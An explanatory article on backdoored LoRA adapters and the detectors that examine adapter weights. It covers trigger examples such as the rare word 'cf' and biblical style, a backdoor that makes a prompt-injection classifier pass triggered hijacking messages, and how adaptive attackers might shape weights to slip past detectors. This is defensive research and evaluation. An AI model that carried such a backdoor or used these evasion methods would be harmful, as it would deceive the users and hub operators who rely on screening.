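# Adaptive attacks on detectors of backdoored adapters

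## What is a backdoored adapter, and who is an adaptive attacker?

An adapter is a small file of changes to some of a large language model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs. The original model, called the base model, stays as published. People train adapters to make a general-purpose model better at one job, such as sorting support tickets or writing database queries, and many upload them for anyone to use. A backdoored adapter also has a hidden behaviour that a secret cue in the input switches on. Researchers have built detectors that look for such adapters by examining the weights alone, without running the model. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and prepares the adapter to get past it.

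### How LoRA changes a frozen model

The commonest kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a cheap substitute for retraining a whole model. A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers, x, by its matrix W₀ and passes on the result. Conventional fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns a separate update, ΔW, so that the layer computes

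h = W₀x + ΔWx, where ΔW = BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and only r columns, while A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is far smaller than d or k. (A fixed constant also scales the product, which changes nothing in the argument.)

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models of around seven billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter stores 131,072 for this matrix, or one for every 128 in the original. The product of B and A is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the update can change every entry of W₀. But it can act in at most 16 independent directions, and any change the adapter's author wants to make to that matrix, benign or malicious, has to fit within them. The singular values of the update measure how strongly it acts in each direction, and several detectors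 start from these values.

Hu and colleagues cut the file for one specialised version of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can permanently add BA to W₀, which leaves the model's speed unchanged, or keep adapters separate and swap them on one shared base model.

Rank 16 is also typical of public adapters. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) surveyed public adapters for seven popular base models in November 2026. Of the 7,077 with a readable configuration file, 7,051 were LoRA adapters, with a median rank of 16. Three quarters of these changed all seven main matrices in every block of the model. In a Llama model with 32 blocks, that makes 224 separate updates, so an attacker has many places to put a backdoor.

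### Why people run strangers' adapters

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) took 958 user-contributed adapters for one Llama model, tuned the strength of each, and tested them on 62 tasks. Many improved on the base model by 1 to 5 per cent, and the best gained more than that on several tasks. Few did meaningfully better than a new adapter trained on a hundred examples of the task. So the main attraction of downloading an adapter is that the user doesn't have to collect data or rent hardware.

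In Kliukovkin's census, 1 per cent of the adapters received 30 per cent of a month's downloads, so one malicious adapter that became popular could reach a large share of users. The descriptions that accompany these files offer little protection. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that of 80 adapters drawn at random from searches for two families of base model, only six passed a basic audit for the base model in question. Of the adapters that loaded properly, 66 per cent belonged to a different base model, and another 18 per cent contained almost no change. None of this implies malice, but it does mean that the label on a public adapter is weak evidence of what the file contains.

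### A backdoor in a classifier

Suppose an adapter makes a language model classify film reviews as "positive" or "negative". Its author has also trained it to answer "positive" whenever the meaningless word "cf" appears, however negative the review. The hidden rule is the backdoor and "cf" is the trigger. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduces PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters, including some very close to this one.

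Two numbers describe such an adapter. Clean accuracy is the share of reviews without the trigger that it labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of reviews with the trigger for which it gives the attacker's answer. A sensible test of attack success counts only reviews whose correct label is "negative", because even a clean adapter would label a positive review containing "cf" as "positive". A clean adapter will still not score exactly zero, because it sometimes mislabels negative reviews as positive.

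*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured clean accuracy and attack success rate on a classifier that labels messages to an AI system as either harmless or attempts to hijack the system with inserted instructions. The attacker wanted the classifier to label a message "harmless" whenever it contained the trigger, a reference to a particular internet standards document. An adapter trained without the backdoor had a clean accuracy of 95.7 per cent and labelled 1.7 per cent of triggered hijacking attempts harmless. A backdoored adapter had the same clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 100 per cent. Both adapters caught 91.7 per cent of the hijacking attempts that lacked the trigger.

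A buyer who ran the standard test set on both would therefore have no way to choose between them, because the test set does not contain the trigger and the buyer does not know what it is. Guessing is unreliable. When Lelle tried other phrases on heavily backdoored adapters, almost any reference to the same series of standards activated the backdoor (96 per cent on average), but similar-looking citations of other standards and security catalogues did so only 17 per cent of the time. A tester who had the right general idea but tried the wrong organisation's documents might have dismissed the result as noise. Triggers can also be stylistic. Some adapters in PADBench respond to a particular sentence structure, and others to text in a biblical style.

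A detector that reads the adapter's weights doesn't have to guess the trigger. The base model is public and unchanged, so any hidden behaviour the adapter adds must lie in its B and A matrices. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that such a detector needs no trigger, no test inputs and no run of the model, which suits a site that has to screen thousands of uploads. It does have to learn from adapters already known to be clean or backdoored, and their detector needs a new set of these for each family of base model. A more basic weakness is that the attacker chose every number in the file the detector reads.

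### What each side controls

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Those in the adapter literature agree on most points. Lelle's attacker controls the training data and the training procedure, can test the adapter for as long as they like before releasing it, and writes its description. The attacker cannot alter the base model, because anyone can check a public copy against its published fingerprint, and cannot change the software that the victim builds around it. Sun and colleagues add that the attacker has no influence after publishing the adapter.

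NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies this kind of tampering as model poisoning and notes that someone must plant a backdoor and someone must later supply its trigger. The second requirement restricts attacks through adapters, because Lelle's attacker cannot insert text into a particular victim's prompts. This hardly matters for the hijacking classifier, which is meant to read messages from outsiders, because the attacker can send it one containing the trigger. If only the owner uses the adapter, the attacker would have to pick a trigger that the owner is likely to type.

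Assumptions about the defender vary more. In Sun and colleagues' work, the defender sees only the adapter's weights and doesn't know its intended task. Lelle's defender also knows the claimed task, holds the base model, can run any test input, and may have a trusted adapter to compare against. A weight-based detector needs only the weights, so it can be used in more places, but if an attacker can make the weights look ordinary, the defender has no other evidence to check.

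The order of moves also favours the attacker, who can make many candidate files in private and publish whichever one looks safest, while the defender judges a finished file once.

### How much the attacker knows

The size of that advantage depends on what the attacker knows about the detector. The usual scale comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which studied image classifiers and distinguished attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of a detector. For adapters, it helps to split limited knowledge into two levels, because knowing what a detector measures is much less useful to an attacker than having a working imitation of it.

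| The attacker's knowledge | What it allows |
|---|---|
| None | Publishing an ordinary backdoored adapter, with no thought of detection |
| The method in general | Avoiding the property of the weights that the detector is known to look for, without any means of checking the result |
| A surrogate detector | Checking each candidate against the attacker's own copy or imitation before publishing |
| The exact detector | Checking each candidate against the defender's own detector, including the score at which it raises an alarm |

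To be adaptive, an attacker must know something about the detection method, which may have leaked or been published. Most headline accuracy figures for detectors assume an attacker who knows nothing about it, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state that their results assume this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, calls success against an unaware attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". It bases this on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

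The same guide does allow the defender to keep a small secret, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A detector's trained parameters and alarm threshold might qualify, but the method itself would not. Keeping the parameters and threshold private may offer little protection, because PADBench is public and an attacker can train a surrogate on the same adapters that the defender used. Sun and colleagues test their detector against this kind of attacker. How much the secret helps then depends on how often an adapter that passes the surrogate also passes the original detector. A site that scans uploads and announces the verdict reveals more, because the attacker can upload candidate adapters and learn whether each one is flagged.

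If an attacker who has the exact detector cannot evade it, an attacker who knows less should not be able to either. But a detector that stops attackers who are unaware of it may fail against all the others.

### Three aims at once

An adaptive attacker has to meet three conditions with a single file. The backdoor has to work when the trigger appears, the adapter has to do its advertised job well enough that people download it and keep it, and the detector has to pass it as benign. Every backdoor attack has to meet the first two conditions, and an adaptive attack adds the third. The third may conflict with the others, because the weight changes that make a backdoor reliable could be the ones a detector picks up. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect such a trade-off between a backdoor's strength and its stealth but did not test it.

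This is why an evasion rate, the share of backdoored adapters that a detector passes, means little on its own. An attacker can always reach 100 per cent by setting every entry of B to zero, which leaves nothing to detect but also removes the backdoor and the adapter's skill. Large changes to the weights can do much the same damage less visibly. An adapter counts as a successful attack only if it gets past the detector and keeps both its attack success rate and its clean accuracy high.

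Averages can hide a detector's failure. Suppose a detector passes fifty of a hundred backdoored adapters, and the attack success rate across all hundred averages 50 per cent after the attacker's changes. If every backdoor works half the time, fifty dangerous adapters got through. If the backdoors never work in the fifty the detector passed and always work in the fifty it caught, no dangerous adapters got through. To tell these cases apart, a study has to score each adapter individually and report the share that meets all three conditions together.

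There is also no obvious success rate below which a weakened backdoor stops counting. An attacker who can try many different messages against a filter needs only a few to get through, so an attack success rate of 40 per cent may be enough. Sun and colleagues kept weak backdoors in PADBench where the attacker's goal was toxic output, because they reasoned that even an occasional success does harm. It is similarly unclear how useful a backdoored adapter must remain. If a typical public adapter improves on its base model by only a few per cent, as Liu and colleagues found, users may not notice when an attacker gives up a point or two of accuracy to pass a scan.

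Detectors must also be judged by their false positive rate, the share of clean adapters that they flag, because a detector that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero but is useless. Even a 1 per cent false positive rate would produce many false alarms on a public hub. Kliukovkin cites a snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories, and if nearly all of them were clean, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag roughly 1,560.

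## What do weight-based detectors measure?

A weight-based detector reduces an adapter to a set of numbers and compares them with the same measurements from adapters known to be clean or backdoored. Four published detectors differ widely in how many numbers they use. One computes a single number for the whole adapter, while another takes in more than a billion. Two depend mainly on singular values.

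### The spectrum of an update

An update ΔW transforms lists of numbers, each of which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Among all input arrows of length one, the longest output has length σ₁, the largest singular value. Among the length-one inputs at right angles to the one that produced that output, the longest output has length σ₂, and so on. An update of rank 16 has at most 16 singular values above zero. The singular values, listed from largest to smallest, form the spectrum.

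The update is then a sum of simple pieces, one for each singular value:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Here v₁ is a pattern in the layer's input, u₁ is what the update adds to the layer's output when that pattern appears, and σ₁ is the strength of the link between them. A detector that keeps only the singular values measures how strong each link is, but not which input pattern it connects to which change in the output.

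Take two invented updates with four singular values each. The lopsided one has the spectrum (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and the even one has (3, 3, 2, 2). Both add up to 10. Concentration is the share of that total that belongs to the largest value:

E = σ₁ / Σσᵢ

This gives 0.80 for the lopsided update and 0.30 for the even one. Spectral entropy uses all the shares, pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, to measure how evenly the update spreads its strength:

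H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one direction has a share of 1. With four singular values, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39, when all four are equal. The lopsided update's shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 contribute 0.18, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.15, for a total entropy of 0.71. The even update's entropy is 1.37, almost the maximum.

Detectors also measure the overall size of an update, usually by its Frobenius norm, √Σσᵢ². This equals the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The lopsided update has a norm of 8.09 and the even one 5.10.

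### Why a backdoor might look lopsided

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to push an update towards the lopsided spectrum because a backdoor is a simple rule: when the trigger appears, give the attacker's response. The update may only need to link one input pattern to one change in the output, and one strong piece of the sum might be enough for that. Learning to solve maths problems or answer questions about a document should take many smaller adjustments in different directions. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) add that an adapter often learns its backdoor from a few highly influential examples, and that the backdoor has to override what the model would otherwise do. Both should make the change more drastic than it is for an ordinary skill.

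The published support for this idea is fairly indirect. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026), which studies the reverse situation, where the base model already has a backdoor and someone trains a clean adapter to try to remove it. Luong and Chen found that the largest singular values of such adapters were far smaller than those of the base model, so the updates were usually too weak to overcome the backdoor. Because this finding concerns clean adapters, it is little evidence about the spectrum of a malicious one.

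Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined the leading direction of one update at layer 21 in clean and backdoored adapters for a Llama model. For each adapter, they listed the 20 words or word fragments that this direction promoted most strongly and recorded the position where the attacker's output first appeared, scoring 21 if it was absent. Clean adapters averaged 21. The average was 4.75 when 5 per cent of the training examples contained the backdoor, 9.59 at 3 per cent, and 20.35 at 1 per cent, which is close to the clean score. The leading direction of a heavily poisoned update therefore does seem to carry part of the backdoor, but in a lightly poisoned update it may show almost no trace of it.

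A harmless adapter can also have a lopsided spectrum. An adapter trained to give a model one narrow behavior, such as ending every reply with the same phrase, also encodes a simple rule. The detector therefore needs clean examples varied enough to include such adapters.

### Why detectors multiply B and A first

An adapter file stores B and A separately, which makes each matrix easier to measure than their product, but many different pairs have the same product. For example, multiplying every entry of B by 10 and dividing every entry of A by 10 changes neither BA nor the model's behavior. But it makes B's norm ten times larger and A's ten times smaller, which raises the ratio between them a hundredfold.

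Lelle included a version of this ratio among 19 candidate statistics, and it did reasonably well on ordinary backdoored adapters, with an AUROC of 0.87. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored adapter above a random clean one, and guessing would give 0.5. An adaptive attacker could give the ratio any value without weakening the backdoor. The ratio also depends on harmless training choices, such as using LoRA+, a variant of LoRA that trains B faster than A.

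All four detectors therefore work from the product BA. Measures of size should also include the constant by which the software multiplies BA, since it is part of the change made to the model. The constant does not affect concentration or entropy, because it does not change any singular value's share of the total.

Computing the singular values of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is slow, so Pitzalis and colleagues use the adapter's low rank to get them from a smaller matrix. They split B into QᵦRᵦ and the transpose of A into QₐRₐ. The columns of each Q have length one and are at right angles to each other, so multiplying a vector by Q doesn't change its length. The singular values of BA are therefore the same as those of RᵦRₐᵀ, which is a 16 by 16 matrix for an adapter of rank 16.

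### Twenty statistics from one layer

Each block of a typical language model has two parts. The attention part lets each word draw on information from other words, and its four main matrices are called query, key, value and output. The feed-forward part then processes each word separately. In Llama and similar models, it has three matrices, called gate, up and down. Most public adapters change all seven of these matrices.

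The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reads the updates to the four attention matrices at layer 21. For each update it computes five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, √Σσᵢ²
- the concentration, σ₁ / Σσᵢ
- the spectral entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is the average of (w − w̄)⁴ divided by the square of their variance, where w is an entry and w̄ is the mean

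Kurtosis is calculated from the individual entries, not from the spectrum. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few entries are far more extreme than the rest.

Five statistics for four matrices make 20 numbers. The detector standardises each one by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, both taken from a calibration set of labelled adapters. It then uses logistic regression, which multiplies each standardised number z by a learned weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total to a probability:

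P(backdoored) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

If the score exceeds a threshold chosen on the calibration adapters, the detector flags the file.

An earlier version of the same paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, added the four updates together, then computed the five statistics once. Its benchmark had 400 clean adapters, trained on eight standard datasets, and 100 backdoored ones. Half of the backdoored adapters responded to rare words and half to particular phrases or patterns, and between 1 and 5 per cent of their training examples contained the trigger. On a test set of 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters, the detector raised one false alarm and missed two backdoors, an accuracy of 97 per cent. Kurtosis and concentration accounted for about 80 per cent of the total weight.

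The scoring example in that version uses a sample adapter with a largest singular value of 8.5, a concentration of 0.92 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3, but these three numbers cannot describe the same update. The first two imply that the singular values add up to about 9.2, and a Frobenius norm can never exceed that sum.

The current version keeps the four matrices separate because the most informative statistic differed between model families. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated this version separately for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and it classified every held-out adapter correctly in all three families.

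That 100 per cent may be largely due to the design of the adapters, which seem to have updated only layer 21. The earlier version says that all of its adapters have rank 16 and target layer 21, and the later one contrasts "the finetuned layer" with "non-finetuned layers". If so, the backdoor had to be in layer 21, which is the layer the detector reads. An adapter that changes all seven matrices in every block of a 28-layer model contains 196 updates, and this detector would read four of them.

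How visible a backdoor is also depends on the layer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared several layers on a combined score of how well clean and backdoored adapters separate, where 0 is the worst result across their tests and 1 the best. At rank 16 the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Rank mattered less. At layer 21 the score was 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32. Rank 32 scored nearly as high as rank 16, although the earlier version had argued that a higher rank would let a backdoor blend into the ordinary changes.

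### A classifier that reads the raw updates

PEFTGuard, a detector by Sun and colleagues, takes in the full query and value updates from every layer and learns which patterns distinguish backdoored adapters, instead of using statistics chosen in advance. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, it stacks 64 grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 1.07 billion values in all. A convolutional layer, a component that image-recognition systems use to find local patterns, shrinks this stack by passing small learned filters over it. Ordinary neural-network layers then classify the adapter as benign or backdoored.

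It is hard to say what PEFTGuard measures, but one experiment suggests that it relies on extreme entries or fine patterns in the grid of adapter weights, which averaging wipes out. On a news-classification task, the standard design, which uses a convolution, reached 98.3 per cent accuracy. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with a step that averages each region of the grid, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. With a step that keeps only the largest value in each region, accuracy was 89.3 per cent.

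PEFTGuard needs many labelled examples, so its developers built PADBench, a collection of 5,900 clean and 7,400 backdoored adapters. They cover seven language models, an image classifier and a model that handles both images and text. A typical group has 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters for the same base model and task, and the backdoored ones were trained on data in which 5 per cent of the examples were poisoned. Sun and colleagues used 80 per cent of each group to train and validate the detector and the rest to test it.

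PEFTGuard classified almost all adapters correctly when the test adapters came from the same group as the training adapters. On Llama-2-7B, average accuracy was 100 per cent for question answering and for both tasks in which the trigger produced toxic text. For news and film-review classification, it ranged from 98.3 to 100 per cent, depending on the trigger. Accuracy was at least 98 per cent for each of five variants of LoRA and each of the seven language models. The detector reached 97 per cent accuracy after training on only 100 adapters.

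Sun and colleagues compared PEFTGuard with four older detectors, all of which examine a model's behavior rather than the adapter's weights. They used one classification task and one task in which the attacker wanted the model to produce toxic text.

| Detector | Accuracy on film-review classification | Accuracy on toxic text generation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | 50% | not applicable |
| AttenTD | 50% | not applicable |
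| PICCOLO | 76% | not applicable |
| MNTD | 88% | 51% |
| PEFTGuard | 99% | 100% |

The older detectors were at a disadvantage. T-Miner was designed for an earlier type of neural network, and AttenTD tests single words as possible triggers, whereas the trigger in the film-review test was a whole sentence. PEFTGuard had been trained on hundreds of adapters with exactly the backdoor it was tested on. The table shows that reading weights can work very well under those conditions, but not which of the two approaches is better in general.

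PADBench also differs from a public hub. Most of its adapters change only the query and value matrices, and most have rank 256, while the median public adapter has rank 16. A typical test is also small, with 50 clean adapters. A detector that raises no false alarms on those 50 could still have a false positive rate of nearly 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That rate would produce thousands of false alarms on a large public hub.

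One group of adapters in PADBench uses AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. The backdoors in this group hardly work, with an average attack success rate of 11.2 per cent, yet PEFTGuard classified every test adapter in the group correctly. At least in this case, it must be detecting traces that poisoned training data leaves in the weights, whether or not the data produced a working backdoor. That is useful for catching careless attackers, but if the traces and the backdoor are partly separate, an adaptive attacker might be able to remove the traces and keep the backdoor.

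### Spectral summaries for every attention head

Z-PEFT, the detector by Pitzalis and colleagues, falls between these two designs. It covers every layer, as PEFTGuard does, but uses summaries of the spectrum instead of the raw weights.

The attention part of a block contains several heads, which work in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Z-PEFT cuts the query update into 32 slices, one for each head, and does the same with the value update and with the sum of the two. For each slice it computes the singular values and records 16 numbers. Eight are the largest singular values themselves. The others are the concentration, the entropy, the sum of the singular values, the Frobenius norm and its square, and three further measures:

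- stable rank, Σσᵢ² / σ₁², a rough count of the directions that matter
- effective rank, e^H, another such count, based on entropy
- excess kurtosis, which Pitzalis and colleagues compute from the singular values, not from the matrix entries

The lopsided update in the earlier example has a stable rank of 1.02 and an effective rank of 2.03, compared with 2.89 and 3.92 for the even update. Both measures are lower for the lopsided update because most of its magnitude lies in one of its four directions.

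Z-PEFT describes a Llama-2-7B adapter with 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers, about 21,845 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses. It feeds them to a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty helps stop the detector from memorising its training set when there are far more numbers per adapter than adapters to train on.

Z-PEFT needs much less memory and time than PEFTGuard. Pitzalis and colleagues calculated that PEFTGuard's inputs for 850 training adapters would fill about 3.3 terabytes of memory, while Z-PEFT's took up 164 megabytes. Z-PEFT finished training in 31 minutes, while PEFTGuard reached the 24-hour limit after almost three passes through its training data. Checking the test adapters took about 14 minutes with Z-PEFT and 1.2 hours with PEFTGuard. Part of the time difference comes from the hardware, because the machine had only 120 gigabytes of memory and had to keep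 loading PEFTGuard's adapters from disk. The five-statistic detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues was faster than both and trained in under 90 seconds.

On new adapters from the groups it had trained on, Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.9986 for Llama-2-7B and at least 0.99 for four other language models. Its accuracy for Llama-2-7B was 97.9 per cent, but Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a defender would not know. They present the accuracy figure as a measure of how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, not as a forecast of accuracy in use.

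Logistic regression adds up weighted numbers, so its decisions are easier to inspect than PEFTGuard's. Pitzalis and colleagues found that concentration, kurtosis, entropy and the two rank measures had most of the influence on those decisions, while the norms and individual singular values generally had less. No single layer or head dominated. In PADBench, the shape of the spectrum seems to matter more than the size of the update, much as the lopsided-spectrum idea predicts.

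### The spread of update sizes

Lelle found nearly the opposite. The detector in that study uses one number, and it concerns size. Lelle's adapters change all seven matrices in each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, which makes 196 updates. For each update, the detector divides the Frobenius norm by the square root of the number of entries:

s = ‖BA‖_F / √(rows × columns)

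This is the typical size of an entry, so large and small matrices can be compared fairly. The final score is the standard deviation of the 196 values of s, which measures how much the updates differ in size.

The score rises in backdoored adapters because some updates grow more than others. On average, updates to the three feed-forward matrices were 1.9 to 2.9 per cent larger in backdoored adapters than in clean ones, while updates to the four attention matrices were 0.4 to 1.4 per cent larger. The gate and up updates, already the largest in clean adapters, grew the most, which widened the spread in update sizes.

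The differences are tiny but consistent. Four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of one ten-thousandth), and 30 backdoored ones scored between 1.062 and 1.119, which gives an AUROC of 1.000. However, Lelle used the same 34 adapters to choose this statistic from the 19 candidates and to set its threshold. A perfect split is unlikely to be luck, but four clean adapters are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. With the threshold at the highest of four clean scores, a fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of exceeding it. The threshold also applies only to one base model and one rank.

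Among Lelle's other candidates, the measures of spectral concentration did little better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle concludes that the data "decisively rejected" the idea that a backdoor appears as one dominant direction. That seems too strong, since the average entropy of the feed-forward updates had an AUROC of 0.917 and was lower in backdoored adapters, as it would be if the idea were right. Measures of size still separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones better than measures of shape did.

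The disagreement may come from how each team built its adapters. If an attacker can change only four matrices at one layer, the backdoor has to fit into a few directions and may well dominate them. With 196 updates available, it can enlarge each one slightly without dominating any of them. Training the same backdoor both ways would test this. If the explanation is right, attackers who train adapters in the usual way would avoid producing much of the signal that concentration-based detectors depend on, even without trying to evade them.

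Lelle also tested which matrices the backdoor depends on. Lelle ran a backdoored adapter on triggered inputs and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the down matrices in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack success rate from 73 to 3 per cent. Replacing those of the value matrices left it at 47 per cent or higher, whichever layers were chosen. In this adapter, the only backdoored one tested, the backdoor depended mainly on the feed-forward matrices, which three of the four detectors do not read.

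Those three detectors might still pick up side effects in the attention matrices, which also changed slightly. PEFTGuard can take in other attention matrices, and Sun and colleagues found 100 per cent accuracy with several combinations of them. But an adapter that changes only feed-forward matrices would contain nothing that any of the three detectors examines. A site that used one of them would need a separate rule for such adapters.

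| Detector | Matrices it reads | Layers it reads | What it computes | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Query, key, value and output | Layer 21 only | Five statistics per matrix, 20 in all | Logistic regression |
| PEFTGuard, by Sun and colleagues | Query and value in most tests | All | Nothing in advance; it takes every entry of each update | Convolutional neural network |
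| Z-PEFT, by Pitzalis and colleagues | Query, value and the sum of the two, split by attention head | All | 16 spectral measures per slice | Logistic regression |
| Lelle | All seven, including the feed-forward matrices | All | The spread of update sizes, a single number | One threshold |

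## How well do the detectors handle attacks they were not trained on?

PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT got their near-perfect scores in tests where the detector had been trained on adapters with the same backdoor as the test adapters, made in the same way. A public hub doesn't know which trigger, adapter type or rank the next malicious upload will use, and an attacker who has never heard of the detector may still pick one it wasn't trained on. Any claim about deliberate evasion therefore has to be compared with how often such adapters go undetected when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection.

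### New triggers

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one kind of trigger and tested it on others. All the adapters did the same news-classification task. The triggers were a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence inserted into the text, a particular sentence structure, and a biblical style. Each cell below gives accuracy, then AUROC.

| Trained on | Tested on rare word | Tested on inserted sentence | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
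|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% / 1.000 | 50% / 0.670 | 50% / 0.722 | 50% / 0.662 |
| Inserted sentence | 54% / 0.851 | 98% / 0.996 | 54% / 0.892 | 64% / 0.965 |
| Sentence structure | 57% / 0.828 | 61% / 0.845 | 99% / 0.998 | 95% / 0.986 |
| Biblical style | 50% / 0.795 | 50% / 0.718 | 50% / 0.849 | 100% / 1.000 |

With an unfamiliar trigger, accuracy was exactly 50 per cent in six of twelve cases and below 65 per cent in all but one. Half the test adapters were clean, so a detector that labels every adapter the same way scores 50 per cent.

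That verdict was almost certainly "benign". All six cases come from the detectors trained on rare words and on biblical style, and both had classified every adapter correctly when the trigger was familiar. The four groups share one pool of clean adapters, so these detectors should have had no trouble with the clean half of each test. The errors must therefore be in the backdoored half, which means that the detectors labelled practically every backdoored adapter with a new trigger as benign, even though none had been designed to evade detection.

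The AUROC figures are better because AUROC measures how well the detector ranks backdoored adapters above clean ones, regardless of its threshold. Suppose clean adapters score between 0.01 and 0.05, backdoored ones score between 0.10 and 0.30, and the detector flags adapters that score 0.50 or higher. Its AUROC is 1, but it flags none of the backdoored adapters. Something like this seems to have happened to the detector trained on inserted sentences, which had an AUROC of 0.965 on the biblical-style adapters but classified only 64 per cent of the test set correctly.

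A defender could respond by lowering the threshold to just above the scores of known clean adapters, which requires no examples of the new attack. I expect this would have helped in these tests, where the clean adapters were familiar. On a hub, clean adapters vary too, so a low threshold would flag many of the unusual ones. The defender also can't tell from an AUROC of 0.85 how many backdoors the detector would catch at a tolerable false positive rate.

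It is hard to predict which new triggers a detector will handle poorly. A detector trained on sentence-structure triggers was 95 per cent accurate on biblical-style triggers, but one trained on biblical-style triggers was 50 per cent accurate on sentence-structure triggers.

### Training on several attacks at once

To improve accuracy on unseen attacks, Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on three of the four attacks and tested it on the fourth. They also added contrastive training, which teaches the classifier to represent adapters with the same label similarly and adapters with different labels differently, and model fusion, which here averaged the parameters of three classifiers trained on the same data. Accuracy on the unseen attack rose to 95 per cent for biblical style, 93 for the inserted sentence, 91 for sentence structure and 90 for the rare word.

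They also removed the components one at a time, with sentence structure as the unseen attack. Contrastive training alone gave 68 per cent accuracy, and fusion alone gave 74 per cent. When they kept both but trained on only two attacks, accuracy fell to between 50 and 59 per cent. The ranking of scores changed much less between contrastive training alone, with an AUROC of 0.972, and the full method, with 0.993. Most of the gain from adding fusion therefore came from moving scores to the correct side of the threshold.

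The broader detector was slightly worse on attacks it had been trained on. Three of the four combinations scored between 93 and 95 per cent on these attacks, where the specialised detectors had scored at least 98.

Pitzalis and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Z-PEFT and two other detectors, PEFTGuard and the single-layer detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. They stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours. The last column below gives the AUROC that Sun and colleagues reported for their improved PEFTGuard.

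| Unseen attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | Single-layer detector | PEFTGuard with contrastive training and fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 | 0.946 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 | 0.922 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 | 0.993 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 | 0.989 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 | 0.963 |

Z-PEFT generalised better than PEFTGuard in tests by Pitzalis and colleagues, who conclude that it generalises best. But a time limit had cut short the training of the PEFTGuard they ran, which also used neither contrastive training nor fusion. The improved version of PEFTGuard has a higher average than Z-PEFT, although the two teams may not have used the same test adapters. Z-PEFT's clear advantage is therefore that it needs less compute.

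Z-PEFT also does better than PEFTGuard when each detector is trained on a single attack. Its average AUROC over the twelve pairings of training and test attacks was 0.872, compared with 0.815 for PEFTGuard, and it scored higher in eight of the twelve. (The published table appears to swap the training and test attacks for PEFTGuard, but correcting this changes neither the average nor the count.) Z-PEFT scored higher in all six pairings where the training attack used the rare word or the biblical style, the two attacks from which PEFTGuard had transferred worst.

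### Is the comparison fair to the single-layer detector?

A mean of 0.468 is worse than guessing, which is surprising given the perfect results that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reported. The results differ partly because Pitzalis and colleagues describe the earlier version of the detector, which uses five numbers, not the later one, which uses 20.

The test adapters were also a poor match for either version of the detector. They contained only query and value updates, two of the four types the detector was designed to read. Their backdoors could spread well beyond layer 21, which the detector's developers had chosen by studying a different model.

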